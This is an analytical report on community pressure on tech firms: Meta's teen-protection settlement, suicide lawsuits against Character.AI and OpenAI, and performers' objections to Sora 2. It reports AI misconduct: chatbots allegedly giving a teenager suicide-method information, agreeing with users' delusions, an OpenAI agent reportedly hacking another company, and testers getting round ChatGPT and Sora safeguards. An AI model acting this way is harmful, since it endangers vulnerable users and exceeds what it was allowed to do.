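| No push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays between mid-August and mid-June | Default; school-hours muting exempts messages, and a parent can adjust the hours | Late February 2027 |
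| Hidden counts of likes and reactions | Default; only a parent can change it | Late February 2027 |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup | Banned outright | Late February 2027 |
| Autoplay control | Optional; a parent can require autoplay to stay off | Late February 2027 |
| Notices after 15 minutes of continuous use, and pauses at 60 and 90 minutes a day | Default | Late December 2026 |
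| Chronological feed of accounts the teenager follows | Optional; a parent can require it | Late December 2026 |
| Age checks for every user | Mandatory | Late August 2027 |

None of these deadlines had arrived by early December 2026. Once in force, the daily limit and overnight block will bind Meta for five years, and most of the other terms will last ten years, according to Meta (2026).

Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count toward the two hours. A teenager who has spent two hours on short clips can therefore still watch a 25-minute video, although Meta may not suggest it. Opening a second account should not give the teenager more time, because Meta has to look for accounts belonging to the same teenager and apply one limit to all of them.

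These protections only work if Meta knows who is under 18. Any commercial age check it uses must misclassify no more than 3 percent of users aged 13 to 15 as adults, and no more than 10 percent of those aged 16 or 17. Meta must treat users as teenagers if it has not assessed their age within 14 days of their opening an account.

An independent auditor paid by Meta will check compliance every year for five years. The two sides had until late October to choose one. The auditor can see internal data and documents. It reports to the states and must publish a summary, the first of which is due in late 2027 at the earliest. If the auditor finds a serious gap, Meta has to produce a plan to fix it. The settlement with Facebook's American moderators included no comparable oversight. Meta also announced a foundation for independent research on social media and teenagers, but PPC Land could not find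 it in the signed agreement, so the states may have no way to enforce that promise.

The settlement guarantees about $12.2 billion, and another $5 billion depends on Meta's rivals. Texas settled separately for over $1 billion, bringing the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta will pay most of the guaranteed money in ten installments of about $1.17 billion, each less than two days of its advertising revenue at the mid-2026 rate. Florida's attorney general, who stayed out of the deal, called the sum "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

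### The $5 billion that depends on rivals

Meta has publicly called on TikTok and YouTube, but not Snap, to adopt the same limits. Under the signed agreement, it is holding back about 30 percent of the money until all three accept equivalent time limits, overnight blocks and age checks, whether by agreement, under a new law or voluntarily with an outside audit. Any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe the states a matching payment before Meta releases the money. If these conditions are not met within ten years, Meta keeps it.

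| | If all three rivals accept matching terms | If one of them refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The states | Receive up to $5 billion more | Never receive it |
| Meta | Pays the $5 billion; its limits last ten years and become stricter | Keeps the $5 billion; its daily limit and overnight block can end after five years |
| TikTok and YouTube | Lose some of teenagers' time, and may have to pay | May gain teenagers whom Instagram has shut out, but still face lawsuits |

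The stricter limits would be one hour per app, with the two-hour total for Facebook and Instagram still in place, and an overnight block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Under the first set of limits, a 15-year-old who now spends three hours a day on Instagram and never opens Facebook would have to stop after two hours, and might well spend the third on TikTok. If every company joins, she could use Instagram for only one hour, but she couldn't spend the other two on TikTok.

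So Meta would save money if its rivals refused, despite publicly asking them to join. It may still want them to agree, because a teenager who moves to TikTok at 15 may stay there as an adult. The contingent payments are also small for Meta, at about $500 million a year against revenue of $201 billion in 2025. The clause protects Meta either way, because either its rivals face the same limits or Meta pays less and can drop its own limits sooner.

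TikTok and YouTube each have a reason to wait, because a company that holds out while the others sign can attract their teenage users late in the evening. Platformer compares the arrangement to a prisoner's dilemma. The states can put pressure on holdouts by suing them, and the clause gives the states a $5 billion incentive to do so. That worries Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) calls the payment a "bounty" for imposing rules on Meta's competitors and says she has found no precedent for it.

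### TikTok's deal with Alabama

TikTok settled first, reaching a deal with Alabama on September 25, days before a trial. CNA's *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* (2026) reports that teenagers there will get a two-hour daily limit, pauses after 15 minutes of use and stricter age checks. Alabama receives $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims*, puts the number needed at 40. Meta, by contrast, offered the states money to bring in its competitors.

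Accounts differ on how TikTok's product changes compare with Meta's. Mallon (2026), in *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal*, reports an overnight curfew and an end to the personalized "For You" page for Alabama's teenagers. Ending that page would go further than Meta's optional chronological feed. But Keller, who compared the two agreements, considers TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak compared to Meta's".

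The clause could also weaken protections for Meta's users. It was supposed to stop states from favoring one company, but if a state gives any rival easier terms than Meta on time limits, age checks or oversight, the state must loosen Meta's terms to match. If Keller is right, Alabama may have to let Meta do less, although Meta is not reported to have asked for this.

YouTube appears to have made no comparable deal with the states by early December 2026, so Meta was still holding the $5 billion. YouTube's parent company, Google, joined Meta and others in settling a school district's claims in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls*, but that was before Meta's agreement with the states.

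### Will the limits help?

Advocates disagree about how much the settlement achieved. Steyer called it proof that "the prospect of paying real money works." Josh Golin, Fairplay's executive director, was disappointed. He told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (*You only get like two hours of alcohol*, 2026) that the deal relies too much on tools for parents and should have turned off by default the recommendation algorithms, which can connect children with predators and lead them to harmful material.

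Volichenko's figure supports both of them. If only one teenager in 600 turns on an optional safety feature, a default limit should reach far more of them, including those whose parents never open the settings. But the chronological feed, which EPIC considers the settlement's most important tool against compulsive use, is optional. If as few teenagers turn it on, it will change almost nothing. Parents can require it, but only if they know about it.

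Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director and the first witness in Oakland, thinks the limits address the wrong problem. He compared them to allowing teenagers two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day, since what the algorithm recommends during those two hours can still harm them. He was more positive about the age checks because they have measurable targets and independent testing.

There is some evidence for hiding likes. Meta tried it in an experiment called Project Daisy, after research linked getting fewer likes with worse mental health in some teenagers, particularly girls. The company has long called the results inconclusive. The attorneys general presented evidence that Meta expected hiding likes to cut advertising revenue by 1 percent and then decided against doing it by default. This suggests that Meta had a financial reason not to hide likes voluntarily, though it doesn't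 show that hiding them works.

The Cybersafety Research Center audited dozens of safety tools from Meta and other companies and found that most fell short, its policy director, Yaël Eisenstat, told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips. EPIC points out that many of the settlement's terms overlap with Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Meta launched in 2024, while the states' lawsuit was pending. However, a court can now hold Meta to those terms. Law professor Leah Plunkett told the Harvard Gazette that determined teenagers will probably still find ways around the limits (*Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?*, 2026).

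New Mexico took its case to judgment instead of settling. In August, its court limited under-18 accounts to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Attorney General Raúl Torrez considers the multistate deal weaker than what New Mexico won, according to Fortune (2026). But the multistate deal's default daily limit is stricter, although parents can lift it.

Other critics of the settlement care more about free speech than about whether the limits work. Lawfare calls it *jawboning*, in which officials pressure a company to restrict speech in ways the Constitution would not let them impose directly. Keller adds that the people affected, including children, had no real chance to challenge the terms. Parents' groups did not negotiate the terms, which may help explain why the algorithm that Golin wanted off by default is still on. Three weeks before the settlement, a federal judge ruled that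 algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech, but higher courts may disagree.

A law would avoid some of these problems because it could cover every platform and would not expire after five or ten years. The attorneys general seem to agree. About two months after the settlement, nearly all of them urged Congress to pass stronger online protections for minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

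## Bereaved families and AI chatbots

Since 2024, families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over chatbots that they believe encouraged a relative to die by suicide. Character.AI's chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot in the world. Unlike Instagram, which mostly shows teenagers things that other people have posted, AI chatbots write their own replies.

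The cases against OpenAI come closest so far to directly testing whether an affected community can change how a frontier AI developer operates. Character.AI is a weaker test. It stopped developing its own models after its founders left and came to rely on open-source ones, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

### Megan Garcia's lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation and advocacy group that worked on the case, calls its suits against Character.AI the first of their kind.

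Garcia relied largely on *product liability*, the law that makes companies pay when a defective product injures someone. A product can be defective because its design is too dangerous or its maker failed to warn of a risk. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove the company was careless. Courts developed these rules for physical goods, so Garcia first had to persuade a judge that an app could count as a product. Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output.

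In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at least at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the ruling. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the chats. This makes it easier for a family to sue over a missing age check than over a bleak remark in a chat.

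On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that by November 25 it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Until then, it limited these conversations to two hours a day and planned to lower the cap gradually (Fortune, 2025). It also introduced a new system for checking ages. Teenagers would still be allowed to make things like videos and stories with the characters.

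This was an unusually large concession, because the company withdrew its main service from a whole group of users. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes it to the lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. TIME also reports that it followed the suits by Garcia and others. The Texas attorney general was already investigating the company, and a day before the announcement two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. These pressures are hard to separate, but the families contributed to most of them, since Garcia and other parents had also been lobbying the lawmakers.

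Child-safety advocates praised the ban, though Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages. There is little public evidence on how well the checks worked.

Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, settled several of the families' cases in January 2026. Neither the payments nor any terms requiring the companies to change their conduct appear to be public. As with Facebook's American moderators, the settlement meant that no trial tested the legal theory. Other courts can follow the 2025 ruling but aren't bound by it.

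### Does the ban bind the buyer?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. On December 2 it announced that a company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million. The bankruptcy court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

Nothing public suggests that the ban binds the buyer. Character.AI adopted it as a company policy, and a new owner can normally change its predecessor's policies. The families' settlements might include a secret term that binds the buyer, but the bankruptcy makes it doubtful that even such a term would hold. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. Such a sale generally lets a buyer take over a business without its old legal obligations.

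The buyer has made a general promise to maintain the platform's "high safety and privacy standards", according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The announcement does not mention the ban on open-ended chat.

Under the terms of Character.AI's sale, no accounts belonging to users under 18, or their data, will transfer to the new owner. Attorneys general had asked the court to block the sale over this issue. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 of them objected, and that they counted 2.1 million minors' accounts among the company's American users. The exclusion meets much of their objection, so they probably deserve some credit for it. But it covers only the minors Character.AI knows about. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult, their account and chat history would still transfer.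 The exclusion also does not stop the new owner from signing up other teenagers.

The buyer would still have to obey state chatbot laws, and families could sue it over any new injuries, but neither constraint amounts to a ban.

### What the Raine family asked for

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California on August 26, 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was then running the GPT-4o model. The Raines allege that the chatbot isolated him from his family and gave him information about methods of suicide.

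The parents who sued OpenAI over their 16-year-old's suicide asked for damages and a court order requiring changes to ChatGPT. Los Angeles Times (2025) lists three of their demands: age verification for all users, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm. ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* adds a fourth, quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor.

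OpenAI responded the same day in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), acknowledging that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when someone first mentioned suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

This admission mattered because it closely matched the family's complaint. The Raines point to OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, in which the model scored 100 percent for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one message at a time, but 73.5 percent in longer conversations. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that the company did not end the conversations or alert his parents.

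### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI has since announced several changes. The table lists the main ones, each beside the closest demand in the Raines' lawsuit. Most of the test results come from the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published in October 2026.

| Date and change | What the Raines had asked for | What OpenAI said about its reasons | What independent testers found |
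|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025: parental controls and alerts | Parental controls | Work had begun earlier in 2025, with advice from experts, advocates and two attorneys general | No alerts from more than a dozen new accounts |
| October 2025: a model update for conversations with people in distress | An end to conversations about methods | To recognize distress better and guide people to support, with help from over 170 mental health experts | On teenage accounts in 2026, ChatGPT missed over a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made |
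| January 2026: age estimation | Age verification | To apply teenage settings automatically | Accounts registered to adults never switched, even when the tester claimed to be 13 |
| May 2026: Trusted Contact, which can alert a friend or relative of an adult user | Nothing similar among the reported demands | To connect people with someone they trust | No published test found |
| August 2026: ChatGPT for Teens | Protections for minors | To support learning and put teenagers' safety first | It refused explicit sexual role-play but still talked like a friend |

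OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how a parent can link their account to a teenager's, block ChatGPT at certain hours and turn off features such as memory. Software also looks for signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm. A small team of trained people reviews the case and contacts the parents if they see signs of acute distress. OpenAI wrote that it was better to alert a parent than to stay silent, even if this sometimes caused a false alarm.

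The institute's results are hard to reconcile with that policy. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on newly linked accounts and received no alerts. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. Waiting for a longer history would reduce false alarms but could miss a teenager who opens an account during a crisis.

The system estimates a user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person is active and what they talk about. OpenAI had promised to use the teenage settings whenever it was unsure, which makes the result with the self-declared 13-year-old especially awkward. The Raines had asked for verification, which would probably catch more teenagers but would also require hundreds of millions of adults to prove their age. Unlike Meta, OpenAI is under no court order that limits how often its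 age checks may mistake teenagers for adults.

ChatGPT for Teens combined many of these protections. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders to take breaks, new alerts about eating disorders and a study mode that guides students through a problem. It also says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The institute ran the same prompts before and after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000 in all, and found that some protections had worsened. It also found that students could get out of parent-set study hours by deleting a short tag from the message box.

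OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that most of the testing might have taken place before its parental controls had fully taken effect, according to AsiaOne's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That could explain the missing alerts, but it is less convincing for the missed crisis referrals, which depend on what ChatGPT writes, not on whether a parent has linked an account. The institute also says it confirmed that its accounts were in the new teen mode before repeating the tests. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies, so its funding gives it no obvious reason to be harsh.

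### Better replies to people in distress

The evidence on crisis handling is more mixed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the October update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. The Decoder reports that the share of responses about suicide that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77 to 91 percent.

The two tests measured different things, so the institute's figure of more than one in four missed referrals is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, though it looks much worse. OpenAI compared replies with its own description of good behavior, while the institute checked whether ChatGPT referred a teenager to crisis help when it should have. A kind reply with nothing dangerous in it could still leave out the hotline.

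Other chatbots have had similar problems. On the day the Raines sued, researchers at the RAND Corporation published a study of how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answered questions about suicide. They concluded that all three needed "further refinement" (Fortune, 2025).

A later update addressed the weakness in long conversations more directly. ChatGPT now uses short summaries of earlier safety concerns to recognize dangers that become clear only over time. According to OpenAI's own published results, this improved safe-response performance by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases.

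Two of the Raines' demands remain largely unmet. OpenAI does not appear to have accepted quarterly audits by an outside monitor. The family also wanted ChatGPT to end certain conversations, but OpenAI trains it to keep talking supportively and direct the person to help. This approach is defensible because someone in crisis might experience a sudden cutoff as rejection. But it relies on the safeguards working late in a long conversation, where OpenAI admits they have been weakest.

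### How much the families caused

OpenAI announced parental controls on the day the Raines sued and launched them 34 days later. OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that work on tools for families had begun earlier in the year. This is plausible, because 34 days is very little time to build account linking, new settings and a team to review alerts. Three weeks before the lawsuit, the company had already said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it did not want to hold people's attention for its own sake.

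But OpenAI's account also suggests that the deaths affected the timing. It wrote on August 26 that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to speak sooner. The post did not name the Raines, but their lawsuit, filed that day, very likely had something to do with the timing.

Public officials also put pressure on OpenAI. The company says the attorneys general of California and Delaware helped inform its parental controls. At the time, both were reviewing its plan to restructure as a business, so they could cause it far more trouble than one family could. They had also raised the recent deaths with the company, so their pressure came partly from the families.

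The Raines most likely got OpenAI to release parental controls sooner and give them more priority. Their influence on ChatGPT for Teens is harder to establish, because by August 2026 the company also faced dozens of other private lawsuits, a lawsuit from Florida and an investigation by 42 states.

### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit in court in November 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said the family's complaint had quoted selectively from his chats.

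Causation is hard for the families to prove. More than 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT by early 2026, and some of them would have died by suicide whether or not it existed, so a death that follows a conversation doesn't by itself show that the conversation contributed. The chat logs are much better evidence, and the Raines have to show only that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, not that it was the only cause. A history of suicidal thoughts doesn't rule that out, and it could even strengthen the argument that Adam needed more protection.

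The two sides also emphasize different parts of the same record. The family says ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, according to CBS News, while OpenAI says the chatbot suggested getting help more than 100 times. Both counts could be right, especially if the safeguards worked early on and failed later.

OpenAI's second argument is that Adam misused the product. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that OpenAI's terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. The terms also required minors to have a parent's consent. This argument seems weaker, since ChatGPT had no parental controls at the time, and a teenager in distress is a foreseeable user of a product that answers personal questions.

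OpenAI invoked Section 230, a US law that protects websites from most liability for what other people post, according to Lawler (2025) in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. Whether the law covers text that a company's own software writes could matter to every chatbot developer.

No jury appears to have decided any of these issues by early December 2026. The California courts have grouped many of the cases into one San Francisco proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerged.

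### From single lawsuits to a campaign

A few legal groups connect most of these families. Tech Justice Law had filed about a dozen complaints against OpenAI before October 2026, often with other firms. One of its partners is the Social Media Victims Law Center, which has represented families against social media companies since 2021. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer product design, has explained the cases to the public. Its *Litigation Case Study* argues that the Raines' suit could change the whole industry, because ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot and a precedent could apply to others.

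The plaintiffs include users as well as parents. Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man, blames ChatGPT for his own mental health crisis. His complaint, published by Tech Justice Law (2025), seeks damages and a court order to protect other users. In 2025, after a relative's breakdown, a Canadian named Etienne Brisson started the Human Line Project, a support group for people with similar experiences. Such groups help people who might otherwise assume they were the only one, and can put members in touch with lawyers and journalists.

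Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 16, 2025. OpenAI announced its plan to estimate users' ages the same day. The company had good reason to want something to show senators, though it must have been considering the idea already.

The clearest legislative result was California's Senate Bill 243, which Garcia had campaigned for and the governor signed in October 2025. The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to software and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a ban on reward systems that encourage heavy use.

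The law is weaker than Character.AI's ban because it lets minors keep chatting. But no company can repeal it, and it applies to every company that runs such a chatbot in California, including any future owner of Character.AI.

### The lawsuits of October 2026

States began suing chatbot companies in 2026, starting with Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI. Bloomberg Government reported that some companies were already changing their practices to prepare for investigations (*Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, 2026). In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in a lawsuit that treats ChatGPT as a defective product and names Altman personally (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*). Days later, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena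 OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026).

OpenAI then faced 13 new complaints in two days. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) examine all of them in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

| Who sued on October 13 and 14, 2026 | Where | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, separately | Each state's own courts | OpenAI falsely claimed that ChatGPT was safe, collected children's data without proper consent, and lost control of AI agents |
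| Four private plaintiffs, with Tech Justice Law | San Francisco | ChatGPT harmed them or, in one case, contributed to a 15-year-old's death |
| A mother and her two children, for a proposed class | Federal court in California | OpenAI unlawfully acquired children's data |

The eight states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. The states rely mainly on consumer-protection law, so they avoid much of the difficulty families have in proving causation, as in the states' case against Meta. They also object to chatbots that seem to share a user's feelings or agree with their delusions, which they see as a way to make users dependent.

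Their complaints about AI agents go well beyond the families' concerns. They cite an incident in July in which an OpenAI agent hacked into another AI company. Iowa also brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests such agents. If that claim survives, a lawsuit that grew out of worries about children could give a court some say over how a frontier developer tests its most capable systems.

The eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are still a much smaller coalition than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023. All but one of the eight are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The 42-state investigation may lead to more lawsuits, but many of those states could wait for the results of the first suits.

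OpenAI replied that it had built protections for younger users that many competitors lack, and that it wanted rules for the entire industry, "not just one company". It also has a reasonable point about timing, since all of the states' allegations may date from before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states answered that the current version was not clearly safer, and the institute's tests a week earlier give that claim some support.

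Some families now want more than better settings. Charbel Habib, whose son Mathias was the 15-year-old in the San Francisco case, accepts that AI may help to cure cancer but asks, "what is the purpose of engaging with children?" Common Sense Media, which helped OpenAI with its parental controls in 2025, now wants the company to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. Character.AI imposed a similar restriction on open-ended chat. OpenAI would lose far more users by doing so, and a court would probably need stronger evidence than it has now to order such a restriction.

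Relatives of people killed in a mass shooting in Canada allege that OpenAI knew eight months before the attack that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan it but did not warn the police, according to the Miami Herald. They want the company to intervene more, which could mean that its staff read more people's private conversations.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

ChatGPT's users have also organized to undo a change that made it safer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users found GPT-4o warmer and better at creative writing, and some thought of it as a friend. They protested on Reddit and other sites under the slogan "keep4o", and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

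Less than three weeks later, the Raines sued over the same model. GPT-5 appears to have been safer, based on OpenAI's own figures. The company said in August that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer unsatisfactory responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. By October, outside experts had reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI and judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 percent fewer than GPT-4o.

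OpenAI had presented the switch mainly as an upgrade, so the users were not knowingly campaigning against a safety measure. They also had a fair complaint that something they relied on had disappeared without warning. But when OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to a more careful model that September, regardless of which model the user had picked, some GPT-4o users objected to that too.

Their victory was temporary. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That was hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom protested again without success.

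The users won their first campaign much faster than the families won anything. Many were paying subscribers who could cancel, and OpenAI only had to restore an existing model. The Raines were asking the company to build new protections, and they had no subscription whose loss would have mattered to it.

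## Performers and OpenAI's video generator

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that turns a written prompt into a short video with sound, along with an invitation-only iPhone app for sharing the videos. Users soon made videos of real people who had not agreed to appear. Actors and the families of dead celebrities objected. Within three weeks, OpenAI had stopped all videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and signed a joint statement with SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union.

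### Who had to give consent

The app showed a feed of ten-second AI-generated clips. Early ones included a fascist SpongeBob and Jesus playing Minecraft, according to Michigan Public's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025). OpenAI's rules on consent depended on who or what appeared in the video.

Living people had to opt in through a feature called *cameo*, which let users give the app their own face and voice, decide who else could use them and withdraw permission later. OpenAI said in its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) that it would block videos of all other real people, including public figures.

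The card does not mention dead people, and OpenAI let users depict them freely as "historical figures". *Dream machine* (2026) reports that in the app's first days this exemption was seen as a feature rather than a problem.

Copyrighted characters could appear in Sora 2 videos unless their owners opted out. OpenAI would not accept a blanket request covering all of a studio's works, and owners had to report violations themselves, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*. An opt-in rule would require the company to get permission first, rather than leaving others to notice problems and complain.

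| Who or what appears | Rule at launch | Rule by late October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | Blocked unless they opted in | Same rule, with stronger blocking and more control over how others used a cameo |
| Martin Luther King Jr. | Allowed | Paused |
| Other dead public figures | Allowed | Allowed unless the estate asked for a block |
| Copyrighted characters | Allowed unless the owner opted out | Blocked unless the owner opted in |

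### Three weeks of complaints

Copyright owners got results first. Within days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that they would have to opt in before Sora could use their characters. Eight days after the launch, users were complaining that Sora refused to generate even characters in the public domain, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. On October 5, OpenAI began letting people restrict what others did with their cameos, according to an update quoted in Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming*.

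The families of the dead had a harder time. On October 7, Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice responded to a complaint about videos of the comedian Robin Williams by writing, "I concur concerning my father. Please stop." OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but said representatives of the "recently deceased" could ask for a block. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reported that the company did not define the term. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* pointed out that Williams died in 2014 and King in 1968.

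On October 17, OpenAI and King's estate announced that they had worked together on the problem. OpenAI paused videos of King while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. It also said that the estates of other historical figures could request a block, and this time it did not limit requests to people who had died recently, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*.

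Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, appeared in Sora videos without his permission. One showed him taking a selfie with Michael Jackson (Welle, *OpenAI Strengthens Deepfake Protections After Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA Raise Concerns*). He reported it to SAG-AFTRA. Two of Hollywood's largest talent agencies were already publicly criticizing OpenAI, and one of them, United Talent Agency, called the use of its clients' likenesses without consent "exploitation, not innovation" (MPR News, 2025).

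The union, Cranston, both agencies and the agents' trade association issued their joint statement with OpenAI on October 20. Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces it. OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations", said it had strengthened its safeguards against copying voices and likenesses without consent, and promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints.

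The evidence that King's estate caused a change is the strongest, because OpenAI named the estate and the pause applied only to King. The evidence for the actors is nearly as strong, but they won less than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's policy had always required living people to opt in, so the union got the company to enforce an existing rule. OpenAI did not explain what it had changed in the software.

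### Did the blocks work?

OpenAI has published little that would help outsiders judge its safeguards. Its system card reports tests of several kinds of harmful video. For sexual content using someone's likeness, the filters caught 98.4 percent of the unsafe videos that testers' prompts produced. The card gives no figure for the kind of video Cranston complained about, which looks harmless but shows people who had not consented.

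Outside testers found gaps:

- NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, got Sora to produce a lookalike of Ukraine's president at least once. Repeat attempts on October 15 and 16 failed, and so did attempts to depict Donald Trump and Elon Musk, according to The Decoder's *The long predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2*.
- Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, tested whether it could register a cameo as someone else. It succeeded within 24 hours with every person it tried, TIME reported. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated system for the purpose.
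- 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* describes a video of a man who closely resembled the streamer Hasan Piker, though not exactly. Sora had refused a request that named him.

NewsGuard's results suggest that the filters for famous politicians were fairly good, and perhaps improving, even before the joint statement. Reality Defender found a more serious weakness, because someone who can register another person's face can bypass the whole consent system. None of these tests clearly came after October 20, so they can't show whether the changes OpenAI announced that day helped.

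Other users did some of the enforcement. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes comments left under Sora videos, including "Stop using celebrity faces without consent" and "This ain't how you respect the deceased." Some users wanted fewer restrictions, and some treated the filters as a puzzle to solve.

### Why the performers won so quickly

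The joint statement came 20 days after the launch, whereas the families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT had no verdict more than a year after the first of them filed. The performers had legal claims, fame and commercial value to OpenAI, and which of these mattered most is an open question.

Their legal position was good, at least in California, where heirs own the rights to a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death, according to Michigan Public (2025). In September 2024 the governor had also signed two laws on digital replicas, one for living performers and one for dead ones. He signed them at the union's Los Angeles headquarters, according to SAG-AFTRA's timeline, which suggests the union had political connections.

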